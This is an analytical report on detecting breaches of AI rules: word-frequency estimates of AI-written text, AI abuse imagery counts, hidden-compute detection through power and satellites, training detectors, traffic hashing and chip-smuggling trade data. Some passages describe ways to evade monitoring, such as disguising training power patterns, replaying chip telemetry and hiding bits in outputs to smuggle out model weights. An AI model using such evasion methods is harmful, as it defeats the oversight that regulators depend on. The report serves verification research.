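Suppose a word appears in 5% of human sentences and 45% of AI sentences (the numbers are invented), and in 90 sentences out of a sample of 1,000, or 9%. Then the estimated share of sentences written by AI is α = (9 − 5) ÷ (45 − 5) = 10%, or about 100 sentences. The word can't reliably identify which sentences those are, because about 45 of the 90 that contain it came from AI and the other 45 from people. Attributing any one of the 90 to AI would be wrong about half the time, and the other 55 or so AI sentences don't contain the word. The estimated share is much more reliable, with a standard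 error (the typical size of a chance error) of about 2 percentage points for 1,000 sentences and about 0.2 for 100,000.

In *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to peer reviews, the reports in which scientists assess each other's papers. They took the human frequencies from reviews submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, from 2018 to 2022. To get the AI frequencies, they had a language model review papers using the conference's own questions.

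They used every adjective instead of a single marker word. For each sentence x, they calculated P(x), the probability that a human sentence would contain exactly that set of adjectives. To do this, they multiplied together the human frequency of each adjective in the sentence and one minus the frequency of each adjective missing from it. Q(x) is the same calculation with the AI frequencies. They then chose the α that made the whole collection of sentences most probable, which is the value that maximises

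L(α) = Σ log[(1 − α) P(x) + α Q(x)]

With only one word, this gives the same 10% as the sum above.

In tests on mixtures of human and AI reviews in known proportions, the method's estimates were within 2.4 percentage points of the true proportion, even for conferences that had supplied none of the training data. The best detector that judged texts one at a time was off by as much as 11.2 points.

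In real peer reviews, the estimated share of sentences that AI had written or substantially changed rose after ChatGPT's release from 1.6% to 10.6% at ICLR and from 1.9% to 9.1% at NeurIPS, both machine learning conferences. It reached 16.9% at EMNLP, a language processing conference. Reviews for the Nature family of journals showed no significant rise. When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT correct only the typos and grammar in human-written reviews, the estimate barely changed, so light proofreading does not explain the increase.

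*Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a later study by an overlapping team, covered 1,121,912 preprints and published papers from January 2020 to September 2024. Its estimates of LLM use at the end of that period were 23% for computer science abstracts and 9% for abstracts in Nature journals, according to a table of earlier results in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026).

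The weak point of this approach is the AI reference text, which depends on the model and instructions researchers choose. Holzwarth and colleagues point out that two teams applied this approach to the same kind of computer science abstracts from early 2024 and got estimates of 35% and 18%.

*Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) estimates AI use without any AI reference text. It adapts the method of studies of excess deaths in the Covid pandemic, which compare actual deaths with the number expected from earlier years. The researchers used 15.1 million biomedical abstracts published since 2010 to project how often each word would have appeared in 2024 if the trend of 2021 and 2022 had continued. "Delves" appeared 28 times as often as projected. The share of abstracts containing the more common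 word "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than projected, which suggests that at least 5.2% of abstracts had been processed with a language model.

Combining words raised this minimum. A set of 291 rarer words gave 13.6%, and a separate set of ten common words gave 13.4%. The final estimate was at least 13.5% of abstracts in 2024. They also checked whether vocabulary often shifts this much, and found that no word exceeded its projection by even one percentage point in any year from 2013 to 2019. The pandemic brought large jumps, but almost entirely in subject words such as "respiratory", whereas the 2024 jumps were in style words.

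The true share, α, can be well above such a minimum, because many AI-edited abstracts would have contained the marker word anyway. In December 2025 the word "these" appeared in 50% of biomedical abstracts, against an expected 33%. Nobody knows how often it appears in AI-edited abstracts, but it can't be more than 100%, so Holzwarth and colleagues calculate that α is at least 17 ÷ 67, or 25%. If the word appeared in 80% of AI-edited abstracts, α would be 36%, and if it appeared in 60%, α would be 63%.

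They narrow this range by using enough marker words that nearly every AI-edited paper should contain at least one. The AI frequency is then close to 100% and the minimum is close to the true share. Applied to the full texts of biomedical papers, the method gives 52% for 2024, 77% for 2025 and 89% for December 2025. *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026) puts the figure for astronomy at 87% in the first half of 2026. These are shares of papers in which a model played some part in the writing, even if it only tidied a paragraph.

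*Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) reports a far lower figure. Researchers ran a detector on 7,251 medical articles individually, and it flagged 2.7% of them. Some of the gap arises because the sample starts in January 2022, before ChatGPT existed. The detector also missed a lot of AI-assisted writing, flagging only six of the fifteen articles that disclosed a language model had helped with the writing.

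The word-frequency estimates also depend on a forecast, and the forecast is getting older. People may pick up words that AI uses often from reading AI text, which would inflate the estimates, or avoid those words so as not to look suspicious. Holzwarth and colleagues think both effects are smaller than the effect of direct AI editing. That seems reasonable for scientists, who are mostly allowed to use AI. Someone breaking a ban has a much stronger reason to delete words like "delves" before publishing, whereas CFC-11 producers had no comparable way to remove their emissions from the air.

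### Lawful use hides the violations

A regulator who knew that AI was used in 89% of papers would still not know how many broke a rule. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) examined 5,114 journals and 5.2 million papers published between January 2021 and June 2025. About 70% of the journals had a policy on AI, and AI use grew just as fast in those journals as in the rest.

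Most of the policies permit AI and ask only that authors disclose it, so this is not clear evidence of mass disobedience. Only 27 journals banned AI outright, too few for He and Bu to analyse separately. They also acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish polishing, which journals usually allow, from generating whole passages, which may break the rules.

Disclosure is easier to check because it gives a declared figure to compare with the measured one, much as scientists compared governments' CFC-11 reports with atmospheric measurements. Of 75,172 full papers published since 2023, only 76 disclosed AI help. In early 2025, measured AI use amounted to about 40 papers for every one that disclosed it. Not all of that gap is rule-breaking, since some journals had no policy and authors may not have known whether using AI to correct their grammar counted.

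Suppose a publisher allows AI polishing but bans AI-drafted text, and 1% of its papers break the ban. The 89% estimate has a standard error of 3 percentage points, so the violations would be too few to detect even if the publisher knew exactly what share of papers used AI within the rules. Most of the practices banned by Article 5 of the AI Act are even harder to detect this way, because they need not produce any published text.

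Text did reveal a breach in one unusual case, in China before the end of August 2023, when lawful use was close to zero. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT there, and the Chinese authorities had their own restrictions. The first major Chinese alternative, Baidu's Ernie Bot, had not yet opened to the general public. Signs of AI in a Chinese abstract from that period therefore probably meant that someone had got round the restrictions.

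Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, trained a classifier on abstracts before and after ChatGPT had polished them, then ran it on preprints. By August 2023 it flagged about 22% of preprints from China and 11% from countries where ChatGPT was available. It also flagged 2 to 4% of preprints from before ChatGPT, so false alarms explain only a small part of the Chinese figure. Bao and colleagues had no usage records to check the results against, and the flagged authors may include a few users of other foreign models. After Ernie Bot opened to everyone, the same words in a Chinese abstract could have come from legal AI use.

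Researchers can also look for the tools people use to evade a ban. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the start of April 2023. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, measured Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which let a user appear to be in another country. On the first working day of the ban, search interest in Italy was 52 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than a projection built from other EU countries. The effect faded over the next three days.

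The decline in VPN searches doesn't show that Italians gave up, because someone who has found a working VPN doesn't need to search again. Italians' use of Tor bridges, which are hard-to-block entry points to an anonymity network, also rose by about 9%, and that increase lasted all week. Such data can show a rush to get round a new ban, but they are a poor guide to how many people are still breaking it a year later. They would not help detect violations of a ban on what an employer does with software it already owns.

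### Counting AI-generated child abuse imagery

AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery is closer to CFC-11, because almost none of it is produced lawfully and so there is little to subtract. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, runs a hotline for reports of child abuse imagery online, and its analysts also search for it. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that they found 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. The headline's 40% compares six months with twelve, while the monthly average nearly tripled, from 376 to 1,052.

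Whether AI-generated child sexual abuse material increased between 2024 and 2025, and by how much, depends on what one counts. The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) counts hotline reports that contained realistic AI material. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026) counts videos, and its *Charity urges for ‘zero tolerance’ of ‘dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse* (2026) counts images and videos together.

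| What the IWF counted | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports with realistic AI material | 193 | 491 | +154% |
| Videos | 13 | 3,440 | +26,362% |
| Images and videos together | about 7,040 (implied by the 14% rise) | 8,029 | +14% |
| Still images (total minus videos) | about 7,030 | about 4,590 | −35% |

The last row is calculated by subtraction because the figure was not published, and it assumes that the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) counted the same way in both years. If it did, the number of still images fell by about a third, even though headlines that year reported records. The IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* notes that creators sometimes generate large sets of images of the same child. A few prolific people or one large collection can therefore shift the image count. The number of reports is probably a better guide to how widely the material has spread,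 although one report can cover a single image or hundreds.

All these counts miss images that people keep on their own devices or swap in private groups. They may also miss AI images that analysts mistake for photographs. The Japan Times reported that most of the AI material the IWF found in the first half of 2025 was so realistic that UK law treats it like real footage. As the software improves, analysts could mistake more AI images for photographs, and the AI count could fall while production rises. The record is also short, because the IWF began monitoring AI imagery only in early 2023. Finally, an image usually doesn't show which program made it, and a regulator would have to know that to enforce the EU's ban on the systems themselves.

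### When reporting changes and violations do not

A hotline count is the number of violations multiplied by the chance that someone finds and reports each one. Suppose there are 10,000 illegal pages and a hotline finds 2% of them, or 200. The next year it hires more analysts and finds 4%. The count doubles to 400, although the number of pages hasn't changed. If the number of pages instead doubles while a move to private groups halves the chance of discovery, the count stays at 200.

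NOAA largely avoided this problem with CFC-11 because it sampled the air on a fixed schedule, whether or not anyone suspected a violation. Hotlines depend partly on reports from the public, which vary with publicity. The EU's new prohibitions on such systems may well bring in more reports because more people know about them. A rise in reports in 2027 would then be weak evidence that the ban had failed.

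One check is whether a different group of people reports the same trend. Children in Britain can report sexual images of themselves through a service called Report Remove. In the first half of 2026, 420 of these reports concerned images the child believed to be fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to the CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. The monthly rate roughly doubled, while the IWF's count of AI images nearly tripled. Because both measures rose, a real increase is more likely, though not all the faked images involved AI, and children may have become more aware of the service.

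Two hotlines that search separately for illegal pages can estimate how many exist by comparing their lists. Suppose the first finds 400 pages, the second finds 300, and 60 are on both lists. The second hotline has found 15% of the first one's pages. If it has also found 15% of all illegal pages, the total is 2,000. This estimate shouldn't change if the first hotline doubles its effort and finds 800 pages, because the overlap should rise to about 120, which is still 15%. Ecologists use the same method to count fish. The estimate will be too low if both hotlines rely on the same tips, because the overlap is then too large. Neither list will contain anything that never leaves a private computer.

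## Computing hardware, electricity and buildings as evidence

Even an AI system whose output is never published needs chips, electricity, cooling, a building and usually a network connection, and a regulator can look for any of these. The largest AI sites use as much power as a steel mill and are hard to hide. But most uses the EU has banned need so little hardware that nobody could spot it from outside.

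### Power use, from one server to 100,000 chips

Researchers usually count hardware in Nvidia's H100 chips. A server with eight of them has a maximum rating of 10.2 kilowatts (kW), according to Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*. Heavy work typically uses about 80% of that, or roughly 1 kW per chip. Cooling adds another 30 to 110%. Parshall assumes 60%, so

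power at the electricity meter ≈ number of chips × 1 kW × 1.6

One server therefore uses about 13 kW, as much as eleven average American homes.

Other estimates differ a little because they count different equipment. For 100,000 H100s, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) gives about 130 megawatts (MW), based on the servers' rated power. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) includes the network switches and gives about 150 MW. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses a round 1 kW per chip for the whole facility.

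| Chips | Power at the meter | Ordinary loads of similar size | Does it stand out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (one server) | 13 kW | 11 American homes | Not in a business |
| 16 | 26 kW | About 943,000 US commercial buildings average more than 25 kW | Only if it has its own meter and runs day and night |
| 1,000 | 1–1.6 MW | Large hospitals, hotels, cold stores | Hardly, from outside |
| 10,000 | 10–16 MW | Paper mills, university campuses | Yes, mainly by its cooling equipment |
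| 100,000 | 130–160 MW | About fifty US industrial sites, such as refineries and steel mills | Yes |

Scoring the moods of call-centre staff takes far fewer than 1,000 chips. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) trained and ran seventeen language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters on a single Nvidia H200 chip. Software that labels a voice as angry or calm is normally much smaller than those models, so one server should be enough for a call centre, and one chip may well be. If 300 desks each have a computer and screen using 100 watts (an assumed figure), they use 30 kW, excluding lighting. One AI chip with its cooling would add about 5%. The employer may not own a chip at all, because a cloud company can run the software in a data centre alongside lawful work.

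Physical observation therefore matters mainly for bans on large models. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, an unreported cluster above the 16-chip limit would be an undeclared site, and inspectors would have to find it before they could determine its use.

### What satellites and public records can find

Almost all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, and the equipment that removes this heat makes a data centre recognisable from above. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a site with 10,000 chips has to remove about 10 MW of heat, usually through cooling towers or large water-cooled plant, yet the building may cover only 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A row of towers beside a small building is therefore unusual enough to justify closer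 inspection.

The cooling equipment for a 1,000-chip installation looks like that of a hospital or supermarket. A 100-chip installation fits in a 12-metre container, with air-conditioning units of a kind found on 43% of American commercial buildings.

One test supports a detection limit of about 10 MW. An image classifier built by Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, recognised every data centre above that size in its sample but missed all four below it, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Four sites are very few, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better than published research.

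Building permits and company documents help identify what a satellite has photographed. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combined permits, documents and satellite images to locate sites containing 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. It looked only for large sites, so a wider search would find more. Separately, it traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, often without learning where the chips were. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million were in China, and the rest belonged to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that about a million chips remain unaccounted for, some perhaps smuggled, which would be enough for ten sites of 100,000 chips each.

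All this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the building. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a determined violator might conceal even 10,000 to 100,000 chips. A government could put them underground. Seismic sensors can pick up vibration from buried cooling equipment, but only from nearby, so they are better for confirming a suspicion than for searching a country. Governments may also be able to hide the power generation. Scher and Thiergart point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts, enough for 100,000 chips.

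The sea is a less promising hiding place, although Teague and colleagues found that satellites would probably not detect the heat from an underwater data centre except in shallow, calm water. Satellites would have a better chance of detecting its construction. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle power cables, and commercial ships carry transponders that report their position. Repairs would also be difficult. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected problems interrupted training about every three hours, and many faults in such clusters require a technician to make physical repairs.

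### Looking for hidden loads on the grid

Electricity companies already find hidden loads smaller than that of a 16-chip AI cluster. Sacramento's utility helped police look for indoor cannabis farms by giving them lists of customers who averaged more than 3.8 kW, about a seventh of what such a cluster uses. A digital rights group has sued over this.

In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s, at some 4,000 sites of 20 to 40 kW each. The utility, BC Hydro, cut the theft by more than 80%. It compared the power entering each part of the network with the power its customers paid for:

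unexplained load = power supplied − customers' metered use − normal losses in the wires

If a line supplies 1,000 kW, its customers' meters add up to 950 kW, and the wires normally lose 20 kW, someone is taking 30 kW without paying.

A violator who pays the bill leaves no such gap, but their pattern of electricity use may still be unusual. Parshall measures this pattern with the load factor, which is average power divided by peak power. Most businesses close at night and have a load factor of about 0.5, while chips that run around the clock have a load factor close to 1.

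A search for buildings with flat electricity loads would also flag some lawful ones. Parshall checked for these among buildings that average more than 50 kW, roughly the load of 32 chips. In a sample of 796 with measured loads, six had a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. If that sample were representative, about 3,700 of the 492,000 American buildings of that size would cause false alarms. An estimate based on a government model of the national building stock is only about eight. Inspectors could visit even 3,700 buildings, so the uncertainty doesn't rule out the method.

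Koopmanschap and Barten are more pessimistic. They argue that a steady 100 kW load has no distinctive signature because the United States has "millions" of mid-sized commercial customers with refrigeration, telecoms equipment or round-the-clock work. That number looks too high, since Parshall's figures from a federal survey show fewer than a million commercial buildings that average at least 25 kW. His building data also suggest that very flat loads are rare. But his data leave out meters that don't serve buildings, such as those at pumping stations.

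The method requires access to electricity-use data. About 85% of commercial meters in the United States are smart meters that record use hourly or every 15 minutes, but privacy law may limit who can see the records. A rival government could withhold or alter its records. Parshall also leaves out sites that generate their own power.

### How long a project could stay hidden

A violator could put the chips behind the meter of a larger customer, where their load would be a small part of the total. Parshall assumes that the host would need to use at least five times as much power as the chips, since otherwise people would notice. About 235,000 American sites are big enough to hide 16 chips. The meter can't show which sites are hiding chips, so inspectors would have to pick sites at random.

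Parshall calculated how many visits a year would give a 95% chance of finding at least one hidden site within two years. He chose two years because a training run much longer than that would lose out to a later one with better hardware and methods. If inspectors always recognise the chips when they visit the right building,

chance that every hidden site escapes = (1 − share of possible hosts inspected) ^ (number of hidden sites)

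With 131 hidden sites, inspectors need to visit about 2.3% of the hosts for a 95% chance of finding at least one. The same formula gives the time they would need for an even chance. The last column below is based on 30,000 inspections a year, about as many as the American workplace safety agency carries out. The final row extends Parshall's calculation to a single site.

| Violation | 16-chip sites needed | Inspections a year for a 95% chance within two years | Time to an even chance of discovery |
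|---|---|---|---|
| Training with 10²⁷ FLOP | 1,313 | 267 | 1–2 days |
| Training with 10²⁶ FLOP | 131 | 2,649 | 15 days |
| Training with 10²⁵ FLOP | 13 | 24,112 | 5 months |
| Running a finished model | 1 | about 112,000 | 4 years |

If inspectors overlooked the chips in half of the right buildings, the times would roughly double.

The last row matters most for a deployment ban. Running an existing model may take only one small site, whereas training a large model takes so much computation that a violator would need many, each adding to the risk of detection. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, and a model with a trillion parameters needs about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. A company could therefore run one copy of a very large model on hardware that the draft treaty would not require it to register. Even training slightly above the treaty's limit of 10²⁴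 FLOP would take only one or two such sites, if they ran for two years.

A large network also needs many technicians, any of whom might reveal it. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* relies on this, since it predicts that an illegal network would need tens of thousands of sites. A single small site, however, might need only one trusted technician.

### Why verification studies turn to declared sites

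Proposals for detecting hidden sites have changed little in the past two years. *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024), an early survey, already included satellite and aerial surveillance, power monitoring, whistleblower protections and inspections. Koopmanschap and Barten compared it with seven later proposals and found that most of the measures were slight variants of one another. None of the proposals established whether its measures would still work as the computing power needed for a violation fell.

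Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, of the three methods, finding hidden chips fails first. Tracking new chips stays feasible for longer because so few companies can make them. Monitoring chips in known facilities also remains effective, since inspectors can check each one however small the forbidden project. The draft treaty relies on all three methods. It would have intelligence agencies and police find existing chips by combining sales records, compulsory reporting, power data and inspections, then move them into monitored sites.

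*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six main layers of verification: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data between chips, sensors that measure things such as power, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. It treats satellite images only as a supplement. The layers that depend on people could start soonest. A determined state could probably evade the technical layers until researchers solve a long list of problems. The study covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so it offers little help with a single server.

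Harack, Trager and colleagues judged in *Verification for International AI Governance* (July 2025) that states could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. Outside observation can show how much a country is investing in chips and power, but reliably determining what the chips are calculating requires that country's cooperation.

### Telling training from inference

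At a declared site, inspectors know where the chips are and can install sensors. Most research so far has focused on distinguishing training from inference, because several proposals restrict training but allow inference.

When many chips train a model together, they all calculate for a fraction of a second and then pause to exchange results. Power use drops by about 30% during each pause, and the cycle repeats about once a second. Chips doing inference answer requests that arrive at irregular times, so their power use usually has no regular cycle.

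A training run's power use rises and falls at a frequency that drifts, because every step has to wait for the slowest chip. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a test for one fixed frequency, which caught 98% of training when the frequency was steady but only 23% when it drifted. They therefore used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave searches that follows a changing frequency. It splits five minutes of power readings into overlapping 16-second pieces and measures the strength of each frequency in each piece. It then looks for the strongest continuous path of frequencies from the first piece to the last, with a penalty for sudden jumps, and triggers an alarm if that path is strong enough.

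This caught at least 96% of undisguised training, with false alarms in 1% of five-minute periods. But a day contains 288 such periods, so a compliant site would set off about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues solved this by combining the periods. For each one they calculate p, the share of compliant periods that look at least as much like training, and then multiply together the values of

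1 ÷ (2√p)

A period with p = 0.01 multiplies the running total by 5, while an ordinary one with p = 0.5 multiplies it by 0.7. The alarm sounds when the total passes 1,000. Five periods in a row at p = 0.01 would trigger it in 25 minutes. At a compliant site the multiplier averages about 1, and the chance of a false alarm stays below about one in a thousand however long the inspectors watch.

The sensor can also go closer to the chips. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200 and took five-second recordings. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses readings from the chip itself, which need no extra equipment. However, the operator's software reports these readings and could replay old ones from a lawful job.

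| | Chip's own readings (Rahman and Tajdari) | Probe on one chip (Gargiulo and Kulp) | Meter for the whole site (Kimpson and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Real chips | One real chip, 1,610 recordings | Simulated power data |
| Readings per second | 1 | 10 million | At least 2 |
| Result without disguise | 98% accuracy | 97% accuracy | At least 96% of five-minute periods caught |
| Result against the hardest disguise tested | 43% caught | 48–88% caught, or at least 98% with an extra rule | 27% of periods caught, but 87% of runs within a day |
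| Who controls the sensor | Operator | Inspector | Inspector |

The methods that Gargiulo and Kulp tried for disguising training slowed it by 28 to 69%. The best disguise against the site meter was an irregular work schedule, which needed 93% more computation to reach the same result in a small experiment.

The site meter is the most practical of the three because inspectors could clamp it onto an existing building's incoming cable, but it is also the least proven. Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data centre, and their false-alarm rates depend on a model of inference power that they had to invent. Some lawful work, such as large batches of automated inference, may also draw power in a regular rhythm. The probe works on real hardware, but inspectors would need access to the chips and probably a permanent presence on site.

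For most deployment bans, none of these sensors can distinguish a violation from permitted use, because running a forbidden model and running a permitted one are both inference. Under Amodei's proposed waiting period, a meter could not show whether a company's newest model was helping to design the next one or an older model was answering customers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that training and inference may become harder to separate as their methods converge.

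A meter would be more useful for checking a complete shutdown. Idle chips still draw some power, and a training site's power use can fall to 20 or 25% of its full load within seconds when work stops, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026). If the authorities ordered a company to switch off its chips and the site kept using most of its normal power, they would have good reason to inspect it.

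### Recording traffic for later checks

To find out which model a site is running, inspectors need to know its inputs and outputs. Companies won't hand over their customers' conversations, and rival governments would refuse to share secret work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, April 2026), a paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes recording hashes of the traffic instead. A hash is a short code calculated from a piece of data. The same data always gives the same hash, changing one letter gives a different one, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data.

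A device on every link between the data centre and the outside world would calculate hashes of the traffic and send only the hashes to the inspectors, while the company stored the traffic itself. Later, the inspectors could pick some hashes and require the company to bring the matching data to a secure facility. Computers there would check that the data gives the same hashes, then rerun the declared model on the same requests and check whether it produces the same answers. The inspectors would learn the result without reading the conversations.

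Inspectors don't have to check many hashes, because the company can't know which ones they will choose. If 1% of the recorded blocks came from an undeclared model, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The size of the blocks is a compromise, because hashing each small packet separately would create a huge number of records, while a single hash for a whole month would force inspectors to rerun a month's work.

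Very small blocks would also endanger privacy. Chatbots often send their answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a model may have only about 200,000 possible tokens. An inspector could hash every token in advance and use the list to look up the answers. Cankaya and colleagues suggest sending about ten tokens together, or hashing many packets at once, which leaves too many possibilities to try.

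The costs look modest. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. For a data centre with 100,000 chips, storing a year of traffic would take about €22.5 million of hard drives in the worst case, less than 1% of the site's cost. Companies already use similar equipment in financial trading and military networks. When they published, nobody had built the complete device, and the design still needed testing against skilled attackers.

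Checking outputs by rerunning the model also leaves a serious leak. The same model can give slightly different answers each time, so checkers must tolerate small differences, and an operator could hide information in them. At about 0.1 hidden bits per token, a 200,000-chip site working at full capacity could send out 40 megabits a second. At that rate, an operator could send out a stolen 1,000-gigabyte model in less than three days. Software that gives more repeatable results would reduce the leak, and some developers have begun to produce it.

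Work that never leaves the site is the greater difficulty for a deployment ban. The device makes it harder to get the results of secret work out, but doesn't stop the work. If a banned model helps to train its successor in the same data centre, very little data may need to enter or leave until the successor is ready. Cankaya and colleagues plan further devices for the links between chips, and these might detect such training. Their proposal also relies on guards or cameras to make sure nobody adds an extra cable, and it can't reveal a second data centre the inspectors don't know about.

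## Trade records and what sanctions evasion teaches

The chips in a hidden data centre must be made, sold, shipped and paid for, and each step normally leaves a record with a company or customs office that has no part in the violation. The closest test for AI is the American export controls that have restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. They limit who can buy hardware, not who can use an AI system, but they have produced the best evidence so far on how people evade AI rules and how they get caught.

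### Comparing two records of the same trade

When goods cross a border, one country records an export and the other records an import. Economists call the comparison of the two figures mirror statistics. The figures rarely match exactly even in honest trade, because import values, unlike export values, include freight and insurance, and goods that leave in December may arrive in January. Investigators therefore look for departures from the usual gap.

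Suppose country A normally reports exporting $100 million of engine parts a year to country B, and B reports importing $105 million. A then bans sales to B's neighbour, C. The next year, A reports $180 million of exports to B, but B records only $63 million of imports. At the usual ratio, B should have recorded $189 million, so $126 million of parts are missing from its import records. If shipments to B travel through C, the missing parts probably stayed there.

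Fisman and Wei (2003), in *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion*, used this method on trade from Hong Kong to China in 1998. For each of 1,663 products they calculated

gap = log(exports reported by Hong Kong) − log(imports reported by China)

and compared it with the Chinese tax on that product. Each extra percentage point of tax went with a gap about 3% larger.

The average gap would have been useless as evidence because it was negative, which taken literally means China received more than Hong Kong sent. Hong Kong passed on over five times as many foreign goods to China as goods of its own, and Chinese customs seem to have recorded some of the foreign goods as Hong Kong's. But the tax was the same either way, so these errors should not have made the gap larger for heavily taxed products. Fisman and Wei could detect evasion in very noisy data because they knew where the incentive to cheat was strongest.

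They also found that importers passed off highly taxed goods as similar goods with a lower tax. In 1996 the gap was 64% higher for the most heavily taxed types of furniture than for the least taxed. China introduced a uniform rate for furniture in 1997, and the difference shrank to about 3%.

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, European exports to Russia more than halved, while exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic, which share a customs union with Russia, rose sharply. To separate evasion from ordinary growth, *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2024) compares these three countries with the rest of the world, the period before sanctions with the period after, and sanctioned goods with other goods. Exports of sanctioned goods to the three countries grew by an extra 25 to 45%, and there had been no such divergence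 before the war.

Much of this trade never arrived. For one category of vehicle parts, Armenia and the Kyrgyz Republic used to record receiving between 89 and 110% of what Europe reported sending them, but in 2022 they recorded 30%. Across all goods, more than $2 billion a year went missing on the way to the three countries, about half of the unusual increase in exports. The trucks generally had to cross Russia, and many presumably unloaded there. As a check, Chupilkin and colleagues looked at European trade with India, which doesn't border the customs union, and found no significant rise in missing goods.

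### How many AI chips reached China

In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz applied mirror statistics to servers, the computers that contain AI chips. This time the exporter's figure was too low, which fits the incentives. Sending restricted chips to China breaks American rules, but selling them inside China is legal, so the importer had little reason to lie to customs.

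| Trade | Exporting side recorded | Importing side recorded | Likely reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong to China, 1998 | The fuller figure | Too little of the heavily taxed goods | Importers avoided tax |
| Europe to Armenia, Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic, 2022–23 | The fuller figure | Over $2 billion a year too little | Goods stopped in Russia |
| Malaysia to China, servers, 2024–25 | $0.6 billion | $3.8 billion | Exporters avoided chip controls |

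The missing $3.2 billion would buy about 100,000 chips at $31,000 each, roughly the price in the largest American smuggling case. Some of the gap may be innocent. Many servers contain no restricted chips, and if a server made in Malaysia reaches China through Singapore, Malaysia may record an export to Singapore while China records an import from Malaysia. The data are consistent with large-scale smuggling but can't prove that any particular server was illegal.

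The most detailed estimate of the total is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). It measures chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would provide the same computing power. Indictments and press investigations describe about 282,000 H100-equivalents that smugglers allegedly diverted, or that went missing, in 2024 and 2025. The cases of the server maker Supermicro and the cloud company Megaspeed account for almost 90% of them.

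To get from known cases to all smuggling, Epoch AI had to guess what share comes to light. Its central guess was 25%, with a range of 10 to 80%, and it drew on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. After discounts for false or exaggerated allegations, its median result implies very roughly 130,000 H100-equivalents from known cases, so

total smuggled ≈ 130,000 ÷ share detected

which gives 520,000 if a quarter of smuggling comes to light, 1.3 million if a tenth does and about 160,000 if four fifths does. Nothing in the case records can settle which of these is right.

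Epoch AI therefore made a second estimate by multiplying the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each might sell. This gave a median of about 700,000, compared with 530,000 from the diversion cases. Combining the two, it estimated that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents (90% range 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. The agreement between the two estimates is only partly reassuring, since they use some of the same news reports and have very wide ranges.

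The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) found 132 online listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces. The sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but sellers can exaggerate, and several may advertise the same chips.

Searching individual shipping records finds far less. C4ADS (2026), an American research group that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments that went to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, less than 1% of the gap in the Malaysian server data. A search like this can only find shipments whose papers name the chips. In October 2026 Malaysian customs stopped $12.2 million of servers that the sender had declared as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026).

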